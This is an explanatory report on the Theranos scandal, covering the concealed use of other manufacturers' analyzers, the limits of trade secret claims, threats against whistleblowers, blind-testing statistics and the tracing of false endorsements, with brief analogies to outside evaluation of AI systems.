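According to the SEC, Holmes also told one investor that Theranos did not buy analyzers from third parties, and she and Balwani told another that the company made all its analyzers at its own plant in Newark, California. Parloff repeated the claim in his Fortune story, which Holmes put in the binders she sent to investors. The binders also had photographs of the Edison and miniLab under the heading "Theranos Systems", but none of the commercial machines.

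Witnesses at the criminal trials testified about the null protocol and the hidden use of other manufacturers' machines, but the account of edited orders comes from allegations in a case the SEC settled.

### Why correct results proved so little

A correct result is evidence about the machine that produced it. A visitor who gives blood, watches a Theranos device run and later gets a correct result will naturally credit that device, even if a Siemens analyzer did the measuring.

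A calculation with invented numbers shows how much it matters which machine produced a result. Suppose a working device gets a test right 95% of the time and a faulty one only 50%. Ten correct results in a row are then about 600 times more likely with the working device (0.95 ÷ 0.5, raised to the tenth power). But suppose there is also a 10% chance that a company with a faulty device would secretly run all ten tests on a commercial machine that is right 95% of the time. The ten results then favor the working device by only about 10 to 1. A thousand more correct results would barely change that ratio, because a company that switched machines would produce them too. The ratio can never exceed 1 divided by the chance of a switch, which here is 10. To get stronger evidence, the visitor has to find out which machine produced the results.

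Theranos showed a retired Quest executive results he thought very good, but he had no idea whether the Edison had produced them. "I was never allowed to go into the lab", he told the Wall Street Journal in a remark quoted in MetaFilter's *Theranos Voids Two Years of Edison Blood-Test Results* (2016). The Mount Sinai researchers faced the same limit. A black-box test like theirs measures whichever machine the company uses that day, and only Theranos knew which one that was.

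A needle in the arm gave outsiders one clue that Theranos was not using its own device, since unmodified commercial analyzers needed venous blood. By the company's own figures, 43% of the tests ordered in late 2014 did not use a fingerstick. Parloff had heard about the needles by May 2014 and asked Holmes why some customers needed them. She said they helped the company handle the volume of samples while it expanded. He couldn't see how, and when he asked again he was told that this was getting into trade secrets. He later called it a "great, flapping red flag" that he had missed.

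### Questions that would have exposed the switch

An investor or a journalist could have put most of the following to Theranos without asking how any assay worked.

1. Which machine ran this test, who made it and what is its serial number? "Our technology" is not an answer, since it can describe a modified Siemens analyzer. A serial number can be checked against the machine itself.
2. What does the machine's raw log show for this sample? A useful log gives the time of the run, the dilution factor, the reading before multiplication, and any errors or earlier attempts. For a device running a null protocol, it should contain no measurement at all. For a modified analyzer, it would show how far the sample had fallen below the approved range.
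3. How many patient results did each model of machine report last month? When Parloff asked a version of this in 2015, Theranos replied that it "could perform" more than 200 tests with its own technologies. The number it had actually been performing was what he needed.
4. Can I choose the tests, and keep my sample in view until the result appears? This would have stopped staff from carrying samples off to another room. Comparing the finished report with the doctor's original order would also have revealed any test that had disappeared.
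5. What analyzers do the company and its subsidiaries own? A question about Theranos alone might have missed machines bought through Protegic.

A dishonest company could forge a log or give a false serial number. But that would be a specific lie that a visit to the machine could expose, and more employees would have to take part in it. Even a genuine log shows only which machine produced a result, so an investor would still need a split-sample comparison to check whether the result is right.

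The timing of a request also matters. Prosecutors never had a usable copy of the clinical database, according to a summary of a 2021 ruling by the law firm Sidley. They received an encrypted copy on August 27, 2018, with a password but without the separate key it also required. Theranos then began dismantling the original, and by August 31 the company had left the building that housed the system. Nobody has been able to open the copy. Judge Davila doubted that the data could have shown how accurate the tests were without outside results to compare them with.

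Theranos's letter of September 2015, written while its laboratory was still running, answers a request for the platform behind every test as of September 22. The letter is addressed "To Whom It May Concern", but Theranos marked it exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, which suggests that it was meant for a government agency. The company sent the current list separately and explained that it changed platforms "from time to time". It had run its last tests on the Edison on June 25, although Arizona alleged that it went on advertising its own technology until at least September 12. Without the start and end dates of each platform's use, a list for September 22 would not have included the Edison or shown that it had only ever run twelve tests.

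## Judging whether the secrecy was needed

Theranos often declined to answer questions about its machines, saying the answers were trade secrets. A company with a real invention can have good reason to do this, and an outsider usually can't inspect the secret to see whether it deserves protection. But the outsider can ask whether the withheld information would help a competitor build the device or would only show a customer whether it works.

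### What trade secret law protects

U.S. federal law (18 U.S.C. § 1839) defines a trade secret as almost any business, scientific or technical information that meets two conditions. Its owner must take reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. A procedure for diluting blood could qualify. So could a file of failed experiments, since it would save a rival the cost of repeating them.

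The owner of a trade secret can sue anyone who obtains it by theft, bribery, deception or espionage, or who reveals it in breach of a duty to keep it secret. A court can award damages and, for willful and malicious conduct, add a penalty of up to twice that amount. Stealing a trade secret can also be a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison.

Trade secret law does not stop a competitor from inventing the same thing independently, or from buying a product and taking it apart to see how it works. Theranos therefore had a legitimate reason not to leave its machines with outsiders.

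An owner doesn't lose a trade secret by telling it to someone who has promised to keep it. The statute provides for this by counting disclosure by a person with a duty of secrecy as a violation of the owner's rights. Companies rely on this rule whenever they show unfinished products to partners and investors under a nondisclosure agreement.

No government office examines trade secrets in advance the way the patent office examines inventions. A company decides for itself what to call a trade secret, and a judge or jury considers whether the label fits only if there is a lawsuit. Faegre Drinker's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Trade Secret Burden of Proof, Vacates $40M Verdict* describes a ruling on who has to prove what in such a lawsuit. In a federal case, the company must prove that others could not readily have found out the information by proper means, while California's own trade secret law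 puts that burden on the person being sued. This kind of uncertainty can matter more than the definition of a trade secret to a former employee who has received a lawyer's letter.

### Agreements, escorts and separated teams

Visitors to Theranos's headquarters had to sign nondisclosure agreements before entering, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Dropout Trade Secrets in Pop Culture* (2022). Security guards then escorted them everywhere, even to the bathroom. The company discouraged employees from discussing their work with one another and advised them not to name Theranos on LinkedIn. Holmes also sued three former employees for misappropriating trade secrets. Theranos pressed many departing employees to sign severance agreements that restricted what they could say about the company, according to Mondaq's *Theranos Whistleblower Claims Fraud Is Not a Trade Secret*, which cites Carreyrou's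 book.

Honest companies take many of these precautions too, so a visitor who had to sign an agreement in the lobby learned little from it about the quality of the blood tests. Separating the teams did more damage. According to IPWatchdog's 2019 commentary *The Dark Side of Secrecy*, the people who ran the machines did not know what the engineers might be doing to fix them. New projects also left staff unsure whether the real breakthrough was happening in the next room. An employee who watched an Edison fail could reasonably think there was a better machine elsewhere in the building.

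Separation also kept employees from comparing what the company told outsiders with what its laboratory was doing. Edlin learned only later that the miniLabs he had set out for visitors had never tested a patient's blood. Cheung, who ran patient samples, could have told him which machines she used.

### The threats against Cheung and Shultz

In spring 2015, Holmes and Balwani learned that Carreyrou was working on a critical article. By May, Balwani had messaged Holmes naming Cheung, Tyler Shultz and the former laboratory director Rosendorff as likely sources. Holmes replied, "I know." Tyler Shultz, a former employee, had earlier taken his concerns about the device directly to Holmes. His grandfather George Shultz, a former secretary of state, sat on Theranos's board. The US government says that Holmes tried to silence all three suspected sources by threatening lawsuits, and tried to stop the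 article before publication.

Cheung had a new job by then. She testified that a man waited in a car all day to hand her a letter from David Boies, Theranos's lead lawyer (BNN Bloomberg, 2021). In it, Boies accused her of stealing trade secrets and defaming the company. She also told The Journal (2019), an Irish news site, that she believes Theranos hired private investigators to follow her.

Shultz has described similar pressure. A Theranos lawyer confronted him at his grandfather's house, and Holmes acknowledged at trial that George Shultz told her he was angry about it. In Boston College's *Theranos Whistleblower Shares His Story*, he recalls his parents telling him to sign whatever the company wanted and move on with his life. He said private investigators followed him, someone stole his lawyer's briefcase from a car, and he slept some nights with a knife beside the bed.

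Holmes gave a different account of her motives. Courthouse News reported that she testified about Cheung, "I followed up with her to stop her from disclosing trade secrets," and denied choosing to threaten her. But she acknowledged that Boies had threatened Cheung with a lawsuit, according to BloombergQuint's *Holmes Says She Edited Misleading Walgreens Report*. She added that she "sure as hell" wished Theranos had treated Cheung differently and listened to her.

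Holmes's explanation could apply to the procedures a laboratory associate learns, which a competitor might want, but Cheung's complaint was about failed controls and deleted data points. Knowing that Edisons kept failing their controls would not have enabled Siemens to build one, and a patient waiting for a result had every reason to want to know it. Holmes conceded at trial that the 2016 report from federal inspectors had vindicated the quality control concerns that Cheung and Shultz brought to her in early 2014.

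### Immunity for confidential reports

Cheung took her complaint to federal health regulators on a lawyer's advice. The federal statute on trade secret theft already exempted reports to a government body with authority over the suspected violation. But the exemption did not protect employees from civil suits under state trade secret law, which was the usual basis for suing over trade secrets.

Congress closed much of this gap in the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which became law on May 11, 2016, about a year after Theranos identified Cheung as a source. Section 1833 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18* now gives a person immunity from both federal and state trade secret law for revealing a secret, on these terms:

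- The person must reveal it in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to an attorney.
- The sole purpose must be to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, which need not be a crime.
- A person may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal.

When lawmakers wrote the whistleblower immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act, they were thinking of employers who use nondisclosure agreements to discourage reports of illegal activity, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017). They based it on an early draft of *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection* (2017), a law review article that proposed letting employees make sealed disclosures to a trusted intermediary. An official or lawyer who receives such a disclosure can act on the evidence without passing the secret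 to a competitor.

The immunity is narrow. It doesn't protect someone who tells a journalist, an investor or a colleague, so it would not have covered Cheung's conversations with Carreyrou. It applies to liability under trade secret law, not to accusations of defamation like the one in Boies's letter. It also doesn't excuse an employee who breaks into files. Employers must mention the immunity in new confidentiality agreements, but an employer that leaves it out can still sue the employee for its actual losses, and loses only the penalty damages and attorney fees it could have won.

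Rogal (2021), in *Secrets, Lies, and Lessons from the Theranos Scandal*, used Theranos to test these rules. She found that laws against retaliation, trade secret statutes and ordinary contract law gave employees some protection, but that this protection was "neither readily accessible nor certain". Theranos could exploit this by extracting nondisclosure agreements and enforcing them aggressively. Kenny (2024), in *Lawfare Tactics and Legal Advice at Theranos*, similarly concludes from Cheung's experience that legal rights offer "scant help in practice", even to someone with a good lawyer.

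One of the first cases under the 2016 law supports them. Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* describes a manager who sued her former employer for discrimination. The employer then accused her of revealing trade secrets to her own attorney. A federal court in Pennsylvania found her immune in March 2018, but only after the company had brought its claim and she or someone else had paid for her defense. A threat of litigation can silence a recent graduate even if the company would lose in court.

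### Holmes's trade secret defense

At her trial, Holmes used trade secrecy to explain why Theranos had not told Walgreens or investors about its modified analyzers. She called the modifications an invention and testified that Theranos understood from its lawyers that it had to protect them as a trade secret, according to Fortune's *Theranos founder testifies her deception was for legitimate business reasons* (2021). Cohen (2021) reports in *Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes owns key allegations during testimony in criminal trial* that she feared the manufacturers because, she said, Siemens had more engineers and more money and "could easily reproduce what we had done".

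She also said that Theranos needed those analyzers because Walgreens changed its plans. Walgreens had first planned to test one customer at a time in its stores, she said, but then asked Theranos to run many samples together in a central laboratory, which the company's own machines were not built to do. PBS's *On third day of testimony, Elizabeth Holmes admits mistakes but denies deception* notes that this conflicted with earlier testimony that Theranos switched because of testing failures and other problems with the Edison.

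Theranos had some reason to fear Siemens. A large manufacturer could have adapted its own analyzers for small samples more easily than Theranos could, and learning that somebody had done it might have been enough to make it try. According to Holmes, the lawyers advised keeping the invention confidential, which is ordinary advice for a start-up.

Holmes went further and said that Theranos would "lose trade secret protection" if it told its partners. A public announcement would have that effect, but a disclosure to someone with a duty of secrecy would not, and Theranos already had its visitors sign nondisclosure agreements. It could have told Walgreens in confidence that most tests would run on other manufacturers' machines, and that it had altered some of those machines, without explaining the alterations. Fierce Biotech's *Theranos trial Elizabeth Holmes admits to using altered Siemens analyzers*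 reports that, by Holmes's own account, Theranos did tell the FDA about the altered machines, so she evidently thought it could do that without losing the secret.

In his closing argument, prosecutor Jeffrey Schenk said that the trade-secret defense, even if jurors accepted it, covered only the machines Theranos had modified. Theranos had also concealed its use of unmodified machines, and O'Brien's *Elizabeth Holmes trial* quotes Schenk as saying of these, "that was just a secret". When Theranos ran a standard Siemens analyzer according to Siemens's own manual, it was not using any Theranos invention that Siemens could steal.

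Fox Business' *The Elizabeth Holmes trial* reports that Schenk also called the excuse a "red herring" and told jurors that trade secrets did not give Holmes permission to make false statements. This point was the bigger problem for her. A company may decline to say which machines it uses, and an investor who dislikes that answer can decline to invest. Partner Fund Management, which later sued Theranos, sent Holmes and Balwani two pages of questions in January 2014 so that there would be "no ambiguity" about what the technology could do. It was told that there were no limitations. When its managing partner had blood drawn from a vein at a Walgreens, Holmes and Balwani assured him that the test had still run on Theranos's device. Refusing to say which machine ran the test would have protected the alterations just as well, and it would have warned him.

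A message from Balwani in 2015 suggests another reason for the silence. Writing privately to Holmes while Carreyrou was investigating, he proposed telling people that Theranos had a large reference laboratory, because "[t]his will shock people". He was worried about how outsiders would react to the laboratory's existence, whereas a competitor would have wanted to know what went on inside it.

Jurors do not give reasons for their verdict, so nobody can say exactly how they judged the trade secret argument. They could have accepted it fully and still convicted Holmes over the other false statements to investors. She did not make trade secrecy a ground of her appeal.

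### Stealth research

Scientists complained about Theranos's secrecy before any journalist exposed the company. Stanford professor John Ioannidis (2015), in *Stealth research*, a viewpoint article in the Journal of the American Medical Association, pointed out that Theranos had appeared in the Wall Street Journal, Fortune, Forbes and other publications but not in the peer-reviewed medical literature. He had searched the medical database PubMed on January 5, 2015, and found two articles with Theranos employees among the authors, both unrelated to the technology the press was describing.

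John Ioannidis used the term "stealth research" for work that companies develop and promote without publishing it for other scientists to examine. It "creates total ambiguity about what evidence can be trusted", he wrote, as quoted in BioSpace's *JAMA Questions Theranos’s Approach to Science*. He did not say that the device failed, and he had no data to show that it did. Theranos's lawyers still tried to get him to recant or soften the criticism, he later told The Stanford Daily. Eleftherios Diamandis, a laboratory scientist, also objected in 2015 that the system had not been independently evaluated and could not be compared with conventional methods, according to Dark Daily (2015).

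Theranos said it withheld data to protect its trade secrets and keep competitors from undermining it. After Carreyrou's first article, it promised to publish the data. In 2016, Kwong noted in *The Importance of Transparency in Scientific Innovation* that the data was still unpublished and that the company planned to release it nearly ten months after the promise.

Ioannidis was right about Theranos, but missing papers are a weak warning sign by themselves. Stanford researchers later looked at 47 health start-ups that had reached valuations above $1 billion, as Healthcare Dive reports. Of these, 22 had no highly cited medical papers (10 of the 18 that were still private and 12 of the 29 that had since been sold or gone public). Unless nearly half of the 47 were frauds, an investor who avoided every company without a highly cited paper would have rejected many honest businesses. Citations also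 take years to build up, and a company can publish a comparison that it ran itself on samples it chose.

Journals also expect authors to describe their methods, which a company with a real trade secret wants to keep to itself. Such a company therefore has a respectable reason to refuse a demand for publication.

IPWatchdog argues instead that trade secret law was not the main problem at Theranos. It blames greed, hubris and denial, along with investors and partners who did not insist on understanding the technology. Apple keeps its products secret until launch, and they work when they go on sale. In IPWatchdog's view, secrecy can also coexist with oversight, and usually does. Drug companies, for example, give the FDA their formulas and test data, which qualified officials examine in confidence.

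That argument is persuasive about what investors could have demanded but less so about employees, because IPWatchdog points to "strong whistleblower protections" in federal law that did not exist in 2015 and that Rogal finds unreliable. It also puts a lot of trust in investors' willingness to insist, but Partner Fund Management did insist, in writing, and received false answers. An outsider needs a check that does not depend on the company's word and that an honest company with secrets to protect could accept.

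### How a device works and whether it works

A customer can find out whether a blood analyzer gives accurate results without learning how it works. A black-box test compares the analyzer's results with known answers, without examining its chemistry, its software or the way it handles a few drops of liquid.

A simple blind comparison for Theranos would have needed 40 patients. The tester and the company would first agree on which blood test to check, such as total cholesterol, and on how large an error would make a result unacceptable. They could use the federal proficiency-testing limit, which was then 10% for cholesterol. Each patient would give a fingerstick sample for the device and, because a fingerstick yields too little blood to share, a venous sample at the same sitting for a trusted reference laboratory. The samples would carry code numbers so that neither side knew the other's result.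 The tester would stay with the device until it produced a result, since otherwise the company could run the samples on another machine.

Suppose that 20% of the device's results are unacceptable. Each sample then has a 0.8 chance of looking fine. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 look fine is

0.8⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 7,500. A device this bad has almost no chance of hiding. At an error rate of 5%, the same calculation gives 0.95⁴⁰, or about 0.13, so a clean result would be much less reassuring.

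| Share of results that are unacceptable | Chance that 40 samples show none | Samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0001 | 14 |
| 5% | 0.13 | 59 |
| 1% | 0.67 | 299 |

A tester who sees no bad results in 40 can be 95% confident that the true rate of bad results is below about 7%, which rules out a terrible device but not a mediocre one.

Failing a device for one bad result would be too strict, because good analyzers occasionally produce one and the reference laboratory also makes mistakes. The tester could instead allow up to four bad results in 40. A device with a 5% error rate would then fail about one time in twenty, and a device with a 20% error rate would pass about one time in thirteen. Both sides can calculate these risks before agreeing to the test.

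Master's figure for potassium gives a sense of how this might have gone at Theranos. He found a 6.2% rate of false alarms. If forty people with normal potassium were tested at that rate, there would have been about a 92% chance of at least one false alarm, with two or three expected on average.

The choice of patients matters as much as their number. The group should include sick people, because testing 40 healthy volunteers would reveal nothing about errors at the high and low levels where doctors make decisions. The calculation also holds only if bad results occur independently. If they come from one faulty batch of cartridges, 40 samples run on a single morning might all be good or all be bad. Spreading the test over several days and machines reduces that risk.

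The test also covers only one substance, while Theranos advertised more than 200 tests, but a tester would not need to try them all. If someone had picked two of 200 tests at random and asked to see both run on the company's own device, the chance that both were among the twelve the Edison ever ran would have been about 1 in 300. Otherwise, Theranos would have had to refuse or admit that the device could not run them, before anyone drew blood.

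None of this would have shown Siemens how to adapt an analyzer, because the tester sees only a closed box and a list of numbers. A tester might take the box apart, which trade secret law alone would not forbid, but the company can forbid it by agreement and keep an employee in the room. With those precautions, the company can hardly object that the test would reveal how the device works.

### When the results are worth hiding

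A blood-testing company could still object that the results themselves are valuable. The legal definition of a trade secret is broad enough to include test data. If a rival learns that the company measures potassium well from a fingerstick, it knows the problem can be solved and may assign more engineers to it. It could also use poor results against the company in its advertising. AI developers make a similar argument when they ask for redactions in outside reports on their systems.

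This objection is weak for a product on sale. Information is not a trade secret if others can readily discover it by proper means, and anyone could buy a Theranos test at Walgreens and compare the result with another laboratory's. The Mount Sinai researchers did so with 60 volunteers, and Siemens or Quest could have done the same at modest cost. Withholding accuracy figures from the public kept them from patients but would have done little to stop competitors, who had the money and expertise to measure accuracy themselves.

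The case for secrecy is also weak once a company has advertised its performance. Theranos promised patients "the highest levels of accuracy" and told investors that its technology beat conventional equipment. A test confirming those claims would have given competitors little beyond a reason to believe them. If the claims were false, secrecy mainly protected the false impression. The law firm Crowell & Moring writes that a company eventually has to show that its information has value because others do not know it, and that hiding damaging information under the name of trade secrets can be fraud.

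The objection is much stronger when the product is not for sale and the company has made no claim about it. Outsiders cannot buy access to a system that an AI developer uses only for its own research. If the system is better than competitors suppose, publishing an accurate figure would tell them something they could not lawfully find out otherwise, and could lead them to spend more on the same approach. A developer may therefore have a real commercial interest in staying silent or giving a low figure. That interest does not excuse a false figure, and it is not evidence about whether the public is safe.

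Such a developer can still let an evaluator with a duty of secrecy see the full results and publish only whether the system is above or below an agreed level, much as a drug regulator reads confidential trial data and announces a decision. Even that answer can reveal something to competitors, and the evaluator has to be competent, independent and able to choose the tasks. IPWatchdog doubts that the drug model would carry over to AI, because regulators could not foresee everything that might go wrong and because the software keeps changing. A black-box result does apply only to the version and the kinds of task tested, so the developer would have to allow new tests as the system changed. These problems are reasons to repeat the test and limit who sees the numbers, but they do not explain a refusal to let anyone run it.

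## Tracing endorsements back to an actual test

An investor or retailer who cannot test a device can still ask whether someone competent has tested it. Theranos cited endorsements from several large drug companies, Johns Hopkins, two national retail chains, the US military and, from July 2015, the Food and Drug Administration. Some of these endorsements were false, and the genuine ones covered much less than people assumed. For each endorsement, it helps to find out who tested what, on whose samples, and what the tester concluded.

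### The drug companies

Before it turned to retail, Theranos worked on clinical trials for drug companies. The work earned about $9.6 million in total, according to the US government, and stopped bringing in revenue in 2011.

In April 2010 Holmes emailed Walgreens three reports with favorable conclusions about the Theranos device. She described them as "independent due diligence reports" from Pfizer, Schering-Plough and GlaxoSmithKline. At trial she admitted that Theranos had written the reports. She had added the companies' logos herself and strengthened the conclusions shortly before sending them.

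Pfizer had formed an unfavorable view of Theranos. BioSpace's *Pfizer Scientist* covers the testimony of Shane Weber, a former Pfizer scientist who thought Theranos's replies to technical questions were oblique, deflective or evasive. Pfizer found Theranos's report on their joint work "not believable" and told Holmes it had no foreseeable use for the device. Nguyen writes that the two companies had no meaningful dealings after 2008. Schering-Plough was also dissatisfied with the report it received and found Holmes "cagey".

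GlaxoSmithKline is a less clear case. Holmes quotes a 2008 statement from the company that the Theranos system "eliminates the need for a lab and provided quality data". This was real praise from a customer, but it concerned a drug company's study, years before Theranos offered more than 200 tests to the public. Holmes told Walgreens that ten of the fifteen largest drug companies had comprehensively validated the technology. Sobol, Heller, Gardner and colleagues (2023), who represented patients suing Walgreens, write in *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Walgreens' Motion for Summary Judgment* that the pharmacy chain's only evidence of this was three documents covering eight tests.

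The SEC complaint and the trial record differ on who wrote the reports. The SEC alleged that a drug company it did not name had co-written one of the three reports in the binders Theranos later gave investors, and that Theranos employees had drafted the other two. Holmes's admission under oath is stronger evidence than an allegation in a settled case, but it concerned the versions she sent to Walgreens. Nguyen writes that representatives of all three companies denied validating the technology or authorizing the use of their logos. The government's appeal brief makes that claim only for Pfizer and Schering-Plough, and the drug company witnesses it mentions from Holmes's trial came from those two companies and Celgene. GlaxoSmithKline may therefore have helped write one report. That would not help Holmes with the Pfizer report, which at least one investor treated as the best evidence he had.

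Walgreens' chief financial officer, Wade Miquelon, believed that Pfizer had written or approved its report. He told jurors that the research impressed him and that he had not noticed the misspelling on another report, from the "Schering Plough Research Institure", according to Fortune's *Theranos CEO Holmes faked pharma backing to lure Walgreens deal, U.S. says* (2021). Holmes had told Walgreens that the reports were confidential.

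Outside advisers urged Walgreens to talk to the drug companies directly. A call to Pfizer would probably have exposed the report. Walgreens gave the documents to Sharon Glave Frazee, a vice president who had worked at LabCorp, and she concluded from them that Theranos appeared to offer "scientifically valid" testing. Frazee had the background to judge a study, but she could not have learned from the report that Pfizer had rejected it.

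### Johns Hopkins and the other Walgreens reviewers

Walgreens later consulted several well-qualified people, but Theranos supplied nearly all the evidence they saw. Much of what we know about these reviews comes from the patients' lawsuit, in which each side had reason to pick the facts that helped its case. The class claims were settled without a jury deciding what Walgreens knew. A judge approved the $44 million settlement in February 2024, according to Keller Rohrback, one of the patients' law firms.

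Johns Hopkins provided the most prestigious review. In April 2010 a team that included the directors of two of its laboratories spent four hours with Theranos. They looked at data from the company and watched a demonstration. In a two-page report, they called the technology "novel and sound", said it could accurately run a wide range of tests, and identified no major weaknesses. The team did not test the device on samples of its own. Miquelon said at trial that the reviewers "were interpreting data they were given as opposed to taking the machine apart".

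The report included a disclaimer that it was not an endorsement of any product. According to Walgreens' *Motion for Summary Judgment as to All Class Claims* (2023), it also disclosed that one of the laboratory directors had been talking to Theranos for two years about using its technology at Hopkins. That does not show bias, but it made Hopkins a possible customer and so not quite a disinterested tester.

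In spring 2011, Holmes visited Hopkins with a machine and thick binders of data, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by KFF Health News' *Beginning Days Of Walgreens-Theranos Partnership In The Spotlight* (2016). A scientist told her that his team needed the device in its own laboratory to verify it for Walgreens, and she agreed to provide one. *Walgreens Reportedly Struck Theranos Deal Without Verifying the Tech* (Mukherjee, 2016) says it never arrived. Walgreens did receive a device, but the blood tests that came with it were unusual and hard to compare with other laboratories' tests.

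Kevin Hunter came closest to arranging a proper comparison. He ran a small laboratory consulting firm, Colaborate, and had spent eight years at Quest. Walgreens hired him in 2010 to help evaluate the partnership. An excerpt from *Bad Blood* published by Knopf Doubleday describes his visit to Theranos that August with Jay Rosan, the Walgreens executive who championed the deal. Hunter wanted Theranos to run a vitamin D test on his blood and Rosan's, and planned for both men to be tested again at Stanford Hospital that evening. He had a pathologist standing by to draw their blood. Holmes said he had given her too little notice, though he had asked two weeks earlier. She also refused to let him see the laboratory.

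Theranos had told Walgreens that the downstairs laboratory was commercially ready, but Carreyrou writes that only research went on there. Theranos had also given Walgreens a list of 192 tests its devices could supposedly handle, but half of them needed methods the Edison did not have.

Hunter then recommended that a reputable laboratory run tests in parallel with Theranos and that Walgreens station someone in Theranos's office. According to Sobol and colleagues, Walgreens did neither and forbade him to open a Theranos device. Walgreens executives eventually asked him to stay away from meetings with Theranos so that they could "get this thing done".

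In Walgreens's account, Hunter was more positive about Theranos. He had reported in June 2010 that the company could be a "game changer", and after the August visit he wrote that he "walked away feeling good". Several Walgreens witnesses testified that he never told them the technology did not work. Courthouse News reported that, at a hearing on the motion, Walgreens's lawyer said there was "no smoking gun" and the patients' lawyer replied that Hunter was the smoking gun.

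Hunter's messages from the time cast doubt on how strongly he objected. But the enthusiastic June report also recommended more work on "the science and scalability" of the system, and a person can be excited about a device and still want it tested. Walgreens lists site visits, consultants, demonstrations and reviews of data as its own checks, but not a comparison like the one Hunter had planned at Stanford.

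In October 2012 Walgreens sent another consultant, Paul Rust, to Theranos for a day. Rust, a former Quest executive, reported that data from proficiency tests showed "excellent performance". He was assigned only to review what Theranos gave him, and he testified that this made him uncomfortable. According to the patients' lawyers, he saw summaries that did not identify the machines, while fuller reports that Walgreens had received in June showed that Theranos had used conventional equipment. If so, the results Rust praised came from other manufacturers' analyzers.

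Nurses at Walgreens clinics raised doubts again after the launch. In 2014 Walgreens's chief medical officer, Harry Leider, reviewed four patients' results and found possible false positives. The patients' lawyers say he recommended examining a larger sample and sending venous blood to a traditional laboratory when Theranos reported an abnormal value. Theranos instead showed him more of its own data, comparing its results with those of other machines. Walgreens says this satisfied him.

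### Safeway and the military

Safeway signed its contract with Theranos in September 2010. The SEC alleged that Safeway signed because Holmes told its chief executive that she had miniaturized the conventional laboratory and that the military was deploying her analyzers on the battlefield. She also gave Safeway the claim about ten of the fifteen largest drug companies. Safeway also invested in Theranos but never offered the tests to the public.

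Safeway's general counsel later asked about a rumor that the analyzers had technical problems. According to the SEC, Holmes and Balwani assured the lawyer that the analyzers had none and could perform 90 percent of the tests doctors usually order. The agency alleged that the two companies had stopped communicating by August 2014, yet Holmes told investors that fall that her service would open in more than 100 Safeway stores in January. An investor who took Safeway's involvement as a sign that it had checked the device would have been relying on a contract based on Holmes's own statements.

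The SEC acknowledged that the military had used Theranos's technology in a study of burns, and put the company's revenue from three Defense Department contracts at about $300,000. At trial, the government put it at about $290,000. The investor Brian Grossman said Holmes and Balwani had put it at $200 million. In its brief, the government describes the $200 million as revenue from the military and drug companies combined, but the true combined total was still under $10 million.

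Holmes's lawyers point to a 2012 trial by US Africa Command, which reported that the device "traveled well and functioned well". Daniel Edlin, the product manager who arranged visitors' tours, testified that it had flown briefly on a helicopter in Africa, though not one used to evacuate the wounded. This was some evidence that the machine could survive a journey and switch on afterwards, but the trial did not compare its blood results with a reference laboratory's. Theranos also sent a few devices to a base in the United States for preliminary evaluation, and Edlin said these could not run the tests the military required.

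Holmes told investors that the military was using the device on medical evacuation helicopters and to treat soldiers in Afghanistan and Iraq. None of that was true, according to Edlin and General James Mattis, who oversaw US operations in the Middle East until March 2013 and later joined the Theranos board. Dark Daily reports that Holmes testified that the military projects were much more limited than investors had recalled. During Hunter's visit in 2010, she had also given Miquelon an American flag that she said had flown over a battlefield in Afghanistan.

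### The FDA's herpes clearance

On July 2, 2015, Theranos announced that the FDA had cleared its test for antibodies to herpes simplex virus 1 in either fingerstick or venous blood samples. This was the best supported of the endorsements. The FDA clears such a test when it accepts the company's evidence that the test is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The company usually runs or pays for the studies, but the agency can demand more data and reject the application.

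The clearance covered one substance on the miniLab, a device Theranos never used to test Walgreens customers. Antibody tests for herpes normally give a yes-or-no answer, so even a very good one is little evidence that the same machine can measure potassium to within a few percent. The clearance also came too late to justify any of the investments in the criminal case, which date from 2013 and 2014.

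Theranos had been claiming the agency's approval for much longer. In its early presentations to Walgreens, the company said the FDA had validated its technology. Walgreens now calls the claim of a 2005 FDA review one of the lies Theranos told it.

### How one endorsement became several

Holmes had her staff assemble binders for potential investors. According to the SEC, a typical binder had a cover letter from her, a slide presentation, the reports with the drug companies' logos, financial projections, and articles from the Wall Street Journal, Wired and Fortune. The Journal wrote in September 2013 that Theranos's methods were more accurate than conventional ones, and Wired wrote in April 2014 that the company could perform hundreds of tests on a drop of blood. The journalists had interviewed Holmes, and according to the U.S. government, she had reviewed and approved the Journal article before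 publication. Investors who read the articles after her letter were therefore getting her account again, under the names of respected publications.

Business partners were part of the same circle of endorsements. Walgreens defends its decision to launch by citing the well-known names on the Theranos board, the supposed military work, the blood testing that Theranos said it was doing at its grocery partner's headquarters, and the health insurers that had agreed to take part in the pilot. Some of those insurers had invested in Theranos. The launch then gave investors a reason to believe the device was ready. In December 2013 Holmes sent existing shareholders the Journal article and the press release about Walgreens, and offered them more shares.

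Some invented numbers show how misleading such a list can be. Suppose a careful tester would endorse a working device 80% of the time and a faulty one 20% of the time. One endorsement then multiplies the odds that the device works by four, so even odds become 4 to 1. Endorsements from five independent testers would multiply the odds by 4⁵, or about 1,000. But if only the first tests the device and the other four trust that endorsement, the odds still rise only fourfold. And if the company wrote the first endorsement itself, and would have done so whether or not the device worked, all five together leave the odds unchanged.

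### What two investors asked for

Grossman was the managing partner of Partner Fund Management, the fund that sent Holmes and Balwani two pages of written questions in January 2014. He asked more than most investors did. In meetings, Holmes showed his team a miniLab and said it was testing patients. She claimed the technology could handle more than a thousand of the billing codes American doctors use for medical procedures. He also had his own blood tested at a Walgreens, where it was drawn from his arm with a needle, which should have been a warning. In each case he took his doubts to Holmes and Balwani and accepted their answers.

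Walgreens could have told Grossman what share of its customers were having blood drawn from a vein. That share never fell below 40%, and in January 2014 Walgreens staff attributed the problem to "Delays in Science". Asking Walgreens which machine ran the tests would not have helped him much. Miquelon testified that Walgreens also believed that "the vast majority" would run on Theranos machines.

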